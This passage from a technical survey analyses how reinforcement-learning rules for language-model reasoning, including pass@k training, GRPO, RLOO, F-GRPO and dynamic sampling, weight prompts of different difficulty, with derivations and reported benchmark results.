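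They checked two other explanations. Lucky guesses could inflate the starting model's score over many attempts, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions that each model could solve. The starting model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Training also makes responses less varied, but sampling the trained model at a higher temperature to restore variety closed only part of the gap between the two models.

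Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones. They tried six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, and found little difference between them. Later results suggest that the choice of algorithm and settings matters more than they found. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. GRPO with eight responses per prompt lowered average pass@256 on six mathematics benchmarks from 70.5% to 64.1%, but GRPO with two responses per prompt raised it to 75.0%. MaxRL also improved pass@k over the starting model in most of its larger runs. Results outside mathematics fit Yue and colleagues' conclusion better. On instruction following, logic puzzles and science questions, every trained version of Qwen2.5-7B had a lower average pass@256 than the starting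 model.

A trainer who wants high pass@k can make it the objective.

### The pass@k weight

Since pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, its derivative with respect to the pass rate is

**w(p) = k(1 − p)^(k−1).**

The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. A success helps only in that case, so the weight falls quickly as a prompt gets easier. The table compares the weight for k = 8 with 1/p, the weight that results from maximizing the log of the pass rate.

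| Pass rate p | pass@8 weight | 1/p | Effective gradient weight, pass@8 | Effective gradient weight, 1/p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7.46 | 100 | 0.074 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 3.83 | 10 | 0.344 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000008 | 1.11 | 0.00000007 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | almost 0 | 1.01 | almost 0 | 0.01 |

Both weights favor hard prompts, but they differ at each end of the range of pass rates. The pass@8 weight never exceeds 8, so it gives a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 only about twice the weight of one at 0.1, while 1/p gives it ten times the weight. On easier prompts, the 1/p weight never falls below RLOO's. The pass@8 weight does once the pass rate exceeds 0.26, and it is close to zero on prompts that the model solves half the time.

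Raising a pass rate from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 0.49 to pass@8. The same 0.09 increase adds only 0.003 when the pass rate starts at 0.50, and about a hundred-millionth when it starts at 0.90. Training for pass@8 is reasonable if users will make eight attempts and can check them all. If they make only one, the objective gives almost no weight to most of the improvement they would notice.

The effective gradient weight is kp(1 − p)^k, which peaks at p = 1/(k + 1). The peak is at 1/2 for k = 1, 1/9 for k = 8 and about 0.06 for k = 16. The choice of k therefore determines which prompt difficulty gets the most weight, and much easier prompts get almost none.

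### Estimating the gradient from one group

The simplest way to apply this weight is to replace p with the measured pass rate, c/N, and multiply each advantage by (1 − c/N)^(k−1). According to Thrampoulidis and colleagues, *Beyond Accuracy* (Mahdavi, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this. The estimate is biased because the average of (1 − c/N)^(k−1) generally differs from (1 − p)^(k−1), and because each response affects the weight on its own score.

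Counting subsets avoids both problems. If c of the N responses in a group are correct, the fraction of possible sets of k responses that contain only failures is C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One minus this fraction is an unbiased estimate of pass@k, and evaluators have used it since 2021. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) extended the idea to the gradient in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. Their rule, PKPO, gives each set of k responses a reward of 1 if any of them is correct, and credits that reward to every response in the set.

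If a group of four responses has one correct response and k = 2, there are six possible pairs. Three of them contain the correct response, so its coefficient is 3/6, or 0.5. Each wrong response belongs to only one successful pair, so its coefficient is 1/6. The update multiplies each response's score by its coefficient and adds the results.

Walder and Karkhanis describe reinforcing wrong responses as encouraging exploration, but the expected update is still exactly the gradient of pass@2, because scores average to zero and only differences between coefficients matter on average. The positive credit can also be pure noise. If three of the four responses are correct, every pair contains a correct response, so all four get the same credit of 0.5, including the wrong one.

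So Walder and Karkhanis subtract a baseline. For each set that contains a response, the baseline is the reward the set would have earned without that response. A response then gets credit only in sets where it is the only correct one. In the group with one correct response, that response keeps its 0.5 and the wrong ones get zero. In the group with three, each correct response is the only correct one in one of the six pairs, so it gets 1/6.

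Thrampoulidis and colleagues start instead from the formula k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p. For each response, they use only the other N − 1 responses in the group to estimate the chance that k − 1 other attempts all fail. This leave-one-out estimate is independent of the response's own score, so the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values, and the update is unbiased. With right-or-wrong rewards, weighting the plain reward by this estimate gives the same coefficients as Walder and Karkhanis's baseline. Thrampoulidis and colleagues then replace the reward with RLOO's advantage, so that wrong responses also contribute, with a negative sign. In the group with one correct response, a wrong response has an advantage of −1/3 and two of the other three responses are wrong, so its coefficient is 2/4 × 2/3 × (−1/3), or −0.11.

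The table gives the coefficients for both groups, with the plug-in weight applied to RLOO's advantages.

| Estimator (N = 4, k = 2) | One correct: correct response | One correct: each wrong response | Three correct: each correct response | Three correct: wrong response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit to every member of a set | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Credit for sole successes | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
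| Leave-one-out weight, RLOO advantage | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Plug-in weight, RLOO advantage (biased) | 0.38 | −0.13 | 0.04 | −0.13 |

Walder and Karkhanis prove that an unbiased estimate of pass@k needs at least k responses per prompt. The unbiased estimators get noisier as k approaches N, because there are fewer sets to average. At k = N there is only one set, so the sole-success version updates the model only when exactly one response in the group is correct.

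The plug-in weight works for any k and decreases smoothly as prompts get easier. Thrampoulidis and colleagues compared it with the unbiased weight, using GRPO's advantages, on a small model learning arithmetic with eight responses per prompt. The unbiased weight did better when they trained for pass@2, but the plug-in weight, which is biased, did better at larger numbers of attempts when they trained for pass@3. They suggest that the unbiased weight may be too noisy when training for pass@3, or may cut off easier prompts too sharply.

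### What PKPO gains and costs

Walder and Karkhanis trained two sizes of Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3.1, sampling 16 responses per prompt and repeating each run three times. They compared ordinary training (k = 1) with training for pass@8. The table covers the two larger models. For the programming task, the reward was the share of tests passed instead of a right-or-wrong score. They also used an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract grid puzzles.

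| Model and test | pass@1, trained with k = 1 | pass@1, trained with k = 8 | pass@16, trained with k = 1 | pass@16, trained with k = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, programming | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |
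| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

On mathematics and programming, these two models gained 5 to 11 points at pass@16 and lost 1.5 to 4 points at pass@1. Some loss is unsurprising, since the objective increases little when a fairly reliable answer becomes more reliable.

On ARC, by contrast, ordinary training stalled. Over the whole run, Gemma solved only 12% of the training puzzles at least once, compared with 84% under pass@8. A model that can barely start on a task has little single-attempt accuracy to lose. Pass@8 weights all very hard prompts almost equally, so the benefit presumably comes from keeping the few easier puzzles from dominating the updates. With a bonus for varied output, the more traditional way to encourage exploration, Gemma reached only 4.0% at pass@1 and 8.9% at pass@16.

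A trainer can also change k during a run. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model had a higher pass@k than an ordinarily trained model for every k above 1 that they tested, with no loss in pass@1.

### Normalizing over sets of responses

In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) also reward sets of k responses, but they normalize the set rewards the way GRPO normalizes single rewards. Their first version divided each group of responses into separate sets. The second drew overlapping sets at random, which used the same responses more efficiently. The final version uses a formula to average over all possible sets, which removes the noise from random drawing.

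Write q for the estimated pass@k of the group. The mean reward over all sets is q, and its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). Every set containing a correct response succeeds, so a correct response gets the advantage

A₁ = (1 − q)/√(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q).

A wrong response belongs to some successful sets and some failed ones, and gets the average of their advantages. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that this average simplifies to −c/(N − c) times A₁. For the group of four with one correct response and k = 2, q is one half, so the correct response gets 1 and each wrong one gets −1/3. Plain GRPO would give them 1.73 and −0.58. If three of the four responses are correct, every pair contains a correct one, so all the advantages are zero.

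In a large group, the gap between the two advantages is A₁/(1 − p), so the weight is

w(p) = (1 − p)^(k/2 − 1)/√(pass@k).

Thrampoulidis and colleagues integrate this to get F(p) = (2/k) arcsin √(pass@k). Dividing by a standard deviation has a similar effect under GRPO, where it turns the pass rate p into 2 arcsin √p.

The division weakens the preference for hard prompts. At k = 8, the weight at p = 0.01 is 28 times the weight at p = 0.5, compared with 119 times for plain pass@8. The division also removes the upper limit on the weight of very hard prompts, which now grows like 1/√(kp) as p approaches 0. With 32 responses per prompt, the effective gradient weight peaks at 8 correct responses for k = 4 and at 4 for k = 8. Chen and colleagues attribute the peak at 8 correct responses to pass@8, but under their formula it occurs at k = 4.

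Chen and colleagues compared this rule with ordinary training, which in their experiments also divides by the standard deviation. They tested text models on Enigmata, a collection of logic and number puzzles, and an image-reading model on two visual reasoning benchmarks. Each entry gives pass@1, then pass@8.

| Model | Before | Ordinary training | Pass@k training | Pass@k, then ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
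| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 4.7% / 10.1% | 12.9% / 21.3% | 17.9% / 29.8% | 30.8% / 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles | 10.9% / 21.6% | 45.2% / 56.0% | 44.5% / 57.4% | 46.8% / 57.9% |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small, images | 62.9% / 76.4% | 63.7% / 78.9% | 63.0% / 80.0% | 64.4% / 80.7% |

The small text model gained on both measures, as Walder and Karkhanis's models did on ARC. The other two models gained slightly at pass@8 and lost slightly at pass@1. Pass@k training followed by ordinary training gave the best result in every row, though the second stage adds training.

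Much of the jump to 30.8% came from cryptographic puzzles, on which the 7-billion-parameter model went from 14.0% after pass@k training to 96.9% after the second stage. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 95.8% on them with ordinary training alone. So pass@k training may have helped the smaller model learn to solve puzzles that the larger one could learn to solve without it, which is useful but doesn't mean that other tasks would show similar gains.

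Wrong responses are rewarded when their set contains a correct one, so some of the benefit might have come from random rewards. Chen and colleagues tested this by flipping the rewards of 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong responses during ordinary training. Performance fell on both measures, and it fell further when they flipped more rewards.

The effect of the objective is hard to separate from the effect of step size. A larger k shrinks the advantages, which slowed training. Raising the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁶ made training with k = 8 faster than training with k = 4.

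### Mixing the two kinds of advantage

Pass@k training learns slowly from prompts of middling difficulty, so Chen and colleagues also tried a mixture:

A = (c/N) × (pass@k advantage) + (1 − c/N) × (ordinary advantage).

Although the pass@k advantage is meant for hard prompts, the mixture gives it most of the weight on easy ones. It is almost zero there, so easy prompts have little effect on training. Hard prompts keep nearly their full GRPO advantage. On the Enigmata puzzles, the model learned faster with the mixture than with pass@k training and finished higher on both pass@1 and pass@8.

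The value of k has little effect on the mixture. With N = 16 responses, c = 8 of them correct, and k = 8, the ordinary advantage of a correct response is 1 and its pass@k advantage is 0.009. The mixture gives 0.504, and would give 0.5 without the pass@k term. Thrampoulidis and colleagues find that, unless k is small compared with N, the mixture is close to GRPO multiplied by 1 − c/N.

### Fading out easy prompts without choosing k

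Multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1 − c/N is therefore a simpler rule with nearly the same effect. In large groups its weight is

w(p) = (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p),

and it maximizes F(p) = arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)). Thrampoulidis and colleagues call the rule skew-R.

The first term of F is half of GRPO's objective. The second is the standard deviation of the reward, which is largest when the model succeeds half the time. Thrampoulidis and colleagues interpret the second term as a *regularizer*, a term that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. They argue, though not formally, that it leaves some probability on other approaches, which might help on new problems. The weight is positive everywhere below p = 1, so raising the pass rate always increases the complete objective, but by less as the pass rate rises.

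The same formula can also be read as applying the pass@2 weight to GRPO's advantages, which multiplies them by 1 − p, up to a constant factor. In large groups, the "regularized" objective is an increasing function of pass@2, so it can be explained without a regularizer.

Kimi 1.5's prioritized sampling, which draws prompts in proportion to 1 − c/N, produces the same weighting with less computation if the trainer uses GRPO's advantages. Suppose a prompt has a measured pass rate of 0.9. Multiplying its advantages by 0.1 still requires a full group of responses for a small update. Sampling the prompt a tenth as often gives the same average update and saves most of that computation, provided that the stored pass rate is up to date.

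Thrampoulidis and colleagues tested skew-R on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with eight responses per prompt and 40 training steps. The averages over three competition benchmarks were:

| Rule | pass@1 | pass@32 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 21.3% | 55.7% | 72.5% |
| Chen and colleagues' mixture, k = 4 | 20.5% | 56.1% | 73.3% |
| Skew-R | 20.5% | 54.7% | 74.4% |

These differences are too small to rank the rules. The three benchmarks have 100 questions in total, and at pass@256 skew-R solved 77 while GRPO solved 75. On one benchmark, skew-R solved one question fewer than GRPO. Thrampoulidis and colleagues present the experiment as preliminary, and it mainly shows that the rule runs without trouble and lowers pass@1 only slightly.

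### Rare correct answers and F-GRPO

Plyusov and colleagues arrive at a similar rule from a concern about correct solutions that are missing from a group. A prompt may have a common correct solution and a rare one. If a group contains the common solution and some failures but not the rare solution, the update makes the common one more likely. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the rare solution can become less likely even while the total pass rate rises.

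Let τ be the probability of sampling the rare solution. The probability that a group of N gives an update but misses that solution is

(1 − τ)^N − (p − τ)^N − (1 − p)^N.

The first term is the chance that no response uses the rare solution. The other two remove the groups in which every response uses the common solution or every response is wrong, which give no update. With p = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the result is 0.45 for groups of 2, 0.66 for groups of 8 and 0.19 for groups of 32. The risk is highest at the commonly used sizes in between, because small groups often give no update and large groups usually include the rare solution.

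In a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct, the total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it concentrated on a small part of the correct answers.

As a remedy, *F-GRPO* multiplies all of a group's GRPO advantages by a *focal factor*, (1 − c/N)^γ, where the trainer chooses γ. The factor is borrowed from a method for training image detectors. With γ = 1, this is skew-R. With γ = 0.5, which Plyusov and colleagues selected in seven of nine mathematics settings, the large-group weight is exactly 1/√p, so the objective is 2√p.

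| Pass rate p | GRPO | Focal, γ = 0.5 | Focal, γ = 1 (skew-R) | Chen and colleagues, k = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 10 | 9.95 | 3.49 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 1.05 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.000001 |

At γ = 0.5, the factor removes the extra weight that GRPO gives to nearly solved prompts and has little other effect. Those prompts still count about as much as they would under RLOO, so this is a much milder change than training for pass@8.

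The remedy follows only loosely from the theory. The factor multiplies every response to a prompt by the same number, so it can't favor a rare solution over a common one. It can only slow the drift on prompts that already produce many successes. Losing a rare solution also doesn't lower pass@k on that prompt if its probability moves to a common one.

Plyusov and colleagues' own maze experiment supports an explanation based on differences between prompts. Each maze had only one accepted path, so correct solutions could not compete with each other, yet the focal factor still helped. Across group sizes from 4 to 128, GRPO finished with a pass@1 of 65.6% to 75.8% and a pass@256 of 67.3% to 76.9%. With γ = 0.5, pass@1 was 74.4% to 93.6% and pass@256 was 75.9% to 96.5%.

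The language-model results are averages over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B. CISPO, like DAPO, is a variant of GRPO.

| Training | Responses per prompt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 8 | 37.2% | 72.0% |
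| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |
| DAPO | 8 | 39.4% | 69.3% |
| DAPO with the focal factor | 8 | 40.5% | 72.5% |
| CISPO | 8 | 39.5% | 73.2% |
| CISPO with the focal factor | 8 | 39.5% | 76.8% |

The focal factor raised pass@256 under all three algorithms without lowering pass@1, and F-GRPO roughly matched the pass@256 that GRPO reached when GRPO used four times as many responses. Plyusov and colleagues repeated the comparison on a Qwen3 model and a Llama model. Average mathematics pass@256 rose in all nine combinations of model and algorithm, by a mean of 3.9 points, and average mathematics pass@1 never fell. The gains are modest, but no other method in this section improved pass@k so consistently without lowering pass@1.

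Smaller steps may account for much of the gain over GRPO. The focal factor shrinks the average advantage, so Plyusov and colleagues also ran plain GRPO with the learning rate reduced by a matching amount. This change recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points gained at pass@256 and 0.5 of the 1.3 points gained at pass@1, which leaves about one point on each measure for the reweighting.

The drift penalty also recovered pass@256 in these runs, whereas Yue and colleagues found that adding one barely changed pass@1 and greatly lowered pass@128. Neither result is likely to hold for drift penalties in general. Groups of two scored higher than F-GRPO at pass@256 with a quarter of the responses, but 2.4 points lower at pass@1.

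## What small groups of responses and prompt filtering do to the weights

With two responses per prompt, GRPO gives the same advantages as RLOO and MaxRL, so it maximizes the average pass rate rather than the arcsine objective. When Plyusov and colleagues compared GRPO in groups of 2, 8 and 32, they were therefore also comparing three different objectives.

The usual formula for a prompt's weight in GRPO, 1/√(p(1 − p)), applies to very large groups of responses. Trainers mostly use 4 to 16 responses per prompt, and many also discard some groups or sample some prompts more often than others. Each of these choices changes the prompt's weight.

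### The exact weight for N responses

Pick one response from a group of N, and let m be the number of correct responses among the other N − 1. Write A₁(m) for its advantage if it is correct and A₀(m) for its advantage if it is wrong. The other responses are independent of this one, so for a fixed m its expected contribution is

p A₁(m) S₁ + (1 − p) A₀(m) S₀ = [A₁(m) − A₀(m)] ∇p.

The count m follows a binomial distribution with N − 1 trials. Averaging over it gives the pass-rate weight:

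**w(p) = Σ [A₁(m) − A₀(m)] · C(N − 1, m) p^m (1 − p)^(N−1−m),**

where m runs from 0 to N − 1. This is a polynomial in p of degree at most N − 1, written in what mathematicians call Bernstein form. Davis and Recht prove it for any advantages that depend only on m and the response's own reward. Zheng proves a version for updates that use only the correct responses.

The gap A₁(m) − A₀(m) is all that differs between the rules:

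- RLOO: 1 for every m.
- GRPO: √((N − 1 − m)/(m + 1)) + √(m/(N − m)).
- MaxRL, in the practical version that skips groups with no correct response: N/(m + 1), except at m = 0, where it is N − 1.

As p approaches 0, the other responses are almost certainly all wrong, so only the m = 0 term remains. The weight therefore approaches 1 for RLOO, √(N − 1) for GRPO and N − 1 for MaxRL. With 16 responses, GRPO's limit is 3.87 and MaxRL's is 15.

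| Pass rate p | GRPO, N = 4 | GRPO, N = 16 | GRPO, large groups | MaxRL, N = 16 | MaxRL, large groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.73 | 3.73 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.69 | 2.85 | 3.3 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.69 | 2.85 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 1.73 | 3.73 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Small groups make GRPO's weights much more even across prompts. In large groups, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 or 0.99 gets five times the weight of one at 0.5. With 16 responses it gets about twice the weight, and with four responses GRPO is close to RLOO with a larger learning rate. Both the usual criticism of GRPO, that it overweights nearly solved prompts, and the usual praise, that it favors hard ones, therefore matter less in practice.

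With a fixed group size, the weight is a polynomial in p, so it stays bounded between p = 0 and p = 1 and cannot match an unbounded weight like 1/p. MaxRL would need groups of about 231 responses to bring its weight at p = 0.01 within 10% of 1/p = 100. Most of the weight on hard prompts also comes from very few responses. At p = 0.01 with 16 responses per group, 90% of GRPO's weight comes from groups with a single success. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that such a success may be a lucky guess, and that GRPO gives it the largest advantage.

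The formula also helps with designing a rule. Davis and Recht suggest choosing the transform F and setting the gap to F′(m/(N − 1)), which approaches the intended weight as N grows if F is smooth. For pass@2, where F′(p) = 2(1 − p), the result is exact for any group of two or more, because m/(N − 1) equals p on average. For ln p, the suggestion fails at m = 0, where F′ is infinite, so the trainer has to choose a finite value, which becomes the weight of the hardest prompts.

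### GRPO's small constant

GRPO's code adds a small constant ε to the standard deviation of a group's rewards. In a finite group, the smallest nonzero standard deviation limits a hard prompt's weight. With 16 responses and one success, that standard deviation is 0.242, so adding an ε of 10⁻⁶ has almost no effect. In an infinitely large group, ε would set a much higher limit of 1/ε, or a million in this case.

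A larger ε does lower the limit. With ε = 0.1, it falls from 3.87 to 2.74 for groups of 16.

### Groups that give no update

All N responses to a prompt are correct with probability p^N and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. The sum of the two is the share of zero-variance groups:

| Pass rate p | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
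| 0.1 or 0.9 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | almost 0 |

With 16 responses per group, most groups give no update once the pass rate falls below 0.042. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives this kind of threshold and reports a run in which 85% of GRPO groups carried no gradient at the worst point.

Zero-variance groups don't bias RLOO. Its weight is exactly 1 at every pass rate, because larger updates from the few groups with a success offset the zero updates from the rest. At p = 0.01 with 16 responses per group, 15% of groups have a success, and their average update is 6.7 times ∇p. Zero-variance groups do waste compute and add noise, since the trainer generates about 108 responses for every group that produces a nonzero update. GRPO and MaxRL have the same problem, and they also give hard prompts less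 weight than their large-group objectives would.

*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that many groups whose responses are all right or all wrong come from sampling too few responses, not from prompts the model always or never solves. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 26.5% of single attempts right but solved 81.3% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. After 400 steps of training, 35.3% of groups of 4 were all correct, compared with 10.2% of groups of 256. The paper understates its case when it gives the chance of eight failures in a row, at a success rate of p = 0.1, as 19% instead of 43%.

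### Dynamic sampling

Choosing which prompts to train on also weights them, as in Kimi 1.5's prioritized sampling. A prompt's total weight is its sampling frequency times w(p). Xiong and colleagues split a desired weight between these two factors. The split matters when successes are rare, because a group with no successes produces a zero update however large its weight.

The best-known filter is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO* (2025). The trainer generates a group of responses for each prompt, discards the groups that are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling new prompts until mixed groups fill the batch. If the trainer discards 60% of groups, each step takes 2.5 times as many responses.

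Dynamic sampling doesn't change how much prompts weigh relative to one another, leaving aside DAPO's averaging over tokens, which can shift weight between prompts. Xiong and colleagues criticize it for favoring prompts of middling difficulty. The filtered batch does contain more of these prompts, but the discarded groups would have added nothing to the update. If a fraction z of all groups gives no update, removing them from the average multiplies every prompt's expected contribution by the same factor, 1/(1 − z). Dynamic sampling therefore keeps the same objective, but takes larger steps and averages over more groups that contribute to the update. It still wastes the responses to hard prompts.

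*Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) trains models to search the web. A version that chose questions uniformly and kept only the mixed groups performed about as well as GRPO.

In *DAPO*'s experiment, adding dynamic sampling as the last of several changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 42% to 50%, but the comparison didn't hold the amount of sampling equal. *DAPO* reports that total training time hardly changed, because the slowest responses determine how long generation takes and the model needed fewer steps. That may not hold on hardware that is already fully used. In a smaller test by Xiong and colleagues, DAPO averaged 45.9% on mathematics benchmarks, between GRPO with 4 responses per prompt (45.3%) and GRPO with 8 (46.1%).

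Some variants do change the weights. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's filter but amplifies the advantages of correct responses to the hard prompts that pass it.

### Filtering by difficulty

A stricter filter also discards some mixed groups, which changes the objective. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) keeps a group only if its measured pass rate lies in a band around one half, such as 0.3 to 0.7. With 16 responses, 5 to 11 must be correct. A prompt with p = 0.1 falls in this band only 1.7% of the time.

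Without the filter, GRPO gives a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 about 1.5 times the weight of a prompt at 0.5. With the filter, the prompt at 0.1 gets only a twentieth of the weight of the one at 0.5, and a prompt at 0.01 gets about a hundred-thousandth. The transform F becomes nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so the objective is close to the number of prompts that the model solves more than half the time. That could suit a user who samples many answers and takes a majority vote, but the filter was not presented that way.

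The argument for the band is that a model can learn the most from prompts whose pass rate p is near one half. The amount to learn is measured by the KL divergence between the starting model and the best model under a drift penalty of size β, with a claimed minimum of p(1 − p)/(2β²). The derivation relies on an approximation that works only when β is large. At β = 0.1, the exact divergence for a prompt with p = 0.5 is 4.3, well below the claimed minimum of 12.5, and for a prompt with p = 0.1 it is 6.7. For the small penalties in common use, the divergence is larger for hard prompts than for those near one half.

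*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) gives another argument for balanced groups by proving that the size of GRPO's gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards. This bound limits how far one group can move the model, though a large gradient isn't necessarily useful.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Bae and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with 16 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, and averaged its scores on five mathematics benchmarks. Plain GRPO reached 26.3%. Removing only the zero-variance groups gave 27.3%, and narrowing the pass-rate band to 0.3–0.7 gave just over 30%. Filters that removed only easy or only hard prompts did worse than plain GRPO. Choosing prompts once, before training, gained at most 2.1 points, probably because the right prompts change as the model improves.

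Some of these differences must come from something other than the objective. Removing only the all-wrong groups gave 24.9%. That run and the one that removed all zero-variance groups ended 2.4 points apart, even though both removals leave the relative weights unchanged. One of the benchmarks also has so few questions that a single answer moves the five-benchmark average by about 0.7 points. The gain from the narrower band is larger than that, but its size is only roughly known from these results.

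The compute spent on discarded responses limits how narrow the band can be. With a band of 0.4 to 0.6 and 16 responses, the trainer keeps only groups with 7, 8 or 9 successes, so it discards 45% of groups even for prompts with a success rate of exactly 0.5. Bae and colleagues found that this setting lengthened training. With moderate bands, the model passed plain GRPO's best validation reward in as little as 60% of the training time, so moderate bands still help when training time is equal.

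### Sampling until successes appear

A trainer can keep sampling hard prompts that have produced no correct response instead of discarding them. If each response is correct with probability p, finding a correct one takes 1/p attempts on average, so harder prompts automatically get more samples. Xiong and colleagues use this idea in two kinds of method, both of which aim to maximize ln p.

The first method estimates each prompt's pass rate p from earlier visits. It samples a number of responses proportional to 1/√p and multiplies their advantages by another 1/√p, so the prompt's total weight is proportional to 1/p. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 gets about seven times as many responses as one with a pass rate of 0.5, and each response has about seven times the weight. The estimate includes a few imaginary attempts so that a run of failures never brings it to zero.

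The second method samples responses in rounds. One version stops sampling a prompt once it has enough correct responses, and another stops once it has enough correct and enough wrong ones. The trainer then picks a small group, half correct and half wrong where possible, and computes the advantages from the pass rate over all the sampled responses.

Choosing a balanced group is itself a weighting. If half the responses in the update are correct, with an advantage of 1 − p, and half are wrong, with an advantage of −p, the expected update is ½(1 − p)S₁ − ½p S₀. The procedure from the second section then gives

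w(p) = ½[(1 − p)/p + p/(1 − p)] = 1/(2p(1 − p)) − 1.

This favors both very hard and very easy prompts, much as the log-odds does. The method's pseudocode stops here, but the paper's final formula also multiplies by 1/p to restore the weight that choosing a fixed-size group removed. The balanced choice already favors hard prompts, so this extra factor makes their weight too large. At p = 0.01, the weight would be 4,950 instead of the intended 100. In practice, a limit on sampling reduces it, because with at most 32 responses, a prompt at p = 0.01 produces no success 72% of the time.

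The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 600 steps, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Responses generated per prompt | Responses used in the update | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 4 | 4 | 45.3% |
| GRPO | 8 | 8 | 46.1% |
| GRPO | 16 | 16 | 47.3% |
| Estimated pass rates | about 8 | about 8 | 46.5% |
| Sample until enough correct | varies, up to 32 | 4 | 46.1% |
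| Sample until enough of both | about 8 to 10 | 4 | 47.6% |

With equal compute, estimating pass rates gained 0.4 points over GRPO with 8 responses, which is too small a gain to mean much without repeated runs. Sampling until there were enough correct and incorrect responses gained 1.5 points, with slightly more generation and less computation in the update. For three other models, Xiong and colleagues compared the sampling methods only with GRPO runs that used less compute. On a 7-billion-parameter model, sampling for both correct and incorrect responses scored 54.6% against GRPO's 53.3%, but each step took 1.6 times as long.

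The version that samples until it has both successes and failures also uses a lot of compute on prompts the model has nearly mastered. Its compute use fell at first as successes became common, then rose again after about 300 steps as it kept sampling to find rare failures. Xiong and colleagues credit those failures for its advantage over the version that requires only successes.

### Giving hard prompts more responses

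Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, start from MaxRL's weight in small groups. Its expected update is the gradient of ln p times

κ = 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1).

With 16 responses, κ is 0.14 at p = 0.01, 0.79 at p = 0.1 and almost exactly 1 for p ≥ 0.5. The hardest prompts, those with p = 0.01, therefore get about a seventh of their weight under the log objective. Dividing the update by κ would correct this on average, but at p = 0.01 it would multiply the variance by 51, and 85% of the groups would still have no correct responses.

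SERA changes the number of responses instead. For a fixed total, it makes the smallest κ in the batch as large as possible, which means making κ equal across prompts:

N = 1 + C/(−ln(1 − p)),

where the trainer chooses C so that the numbers add up to the budget. For hard prompts this is close to 1 + C/p. Suppose the five example prompts share 80 responses, and no prompt can have fewer than 2 or more than 64. After rounding, the prompt at 0.01 gets 64 responses, the one at 0.1 gets 10 and the other three get 2 each. Their κ values are then 0.47, 0.61, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. The largest is about twice the smallest, compared with seven times when every prompt gets 16 responses.

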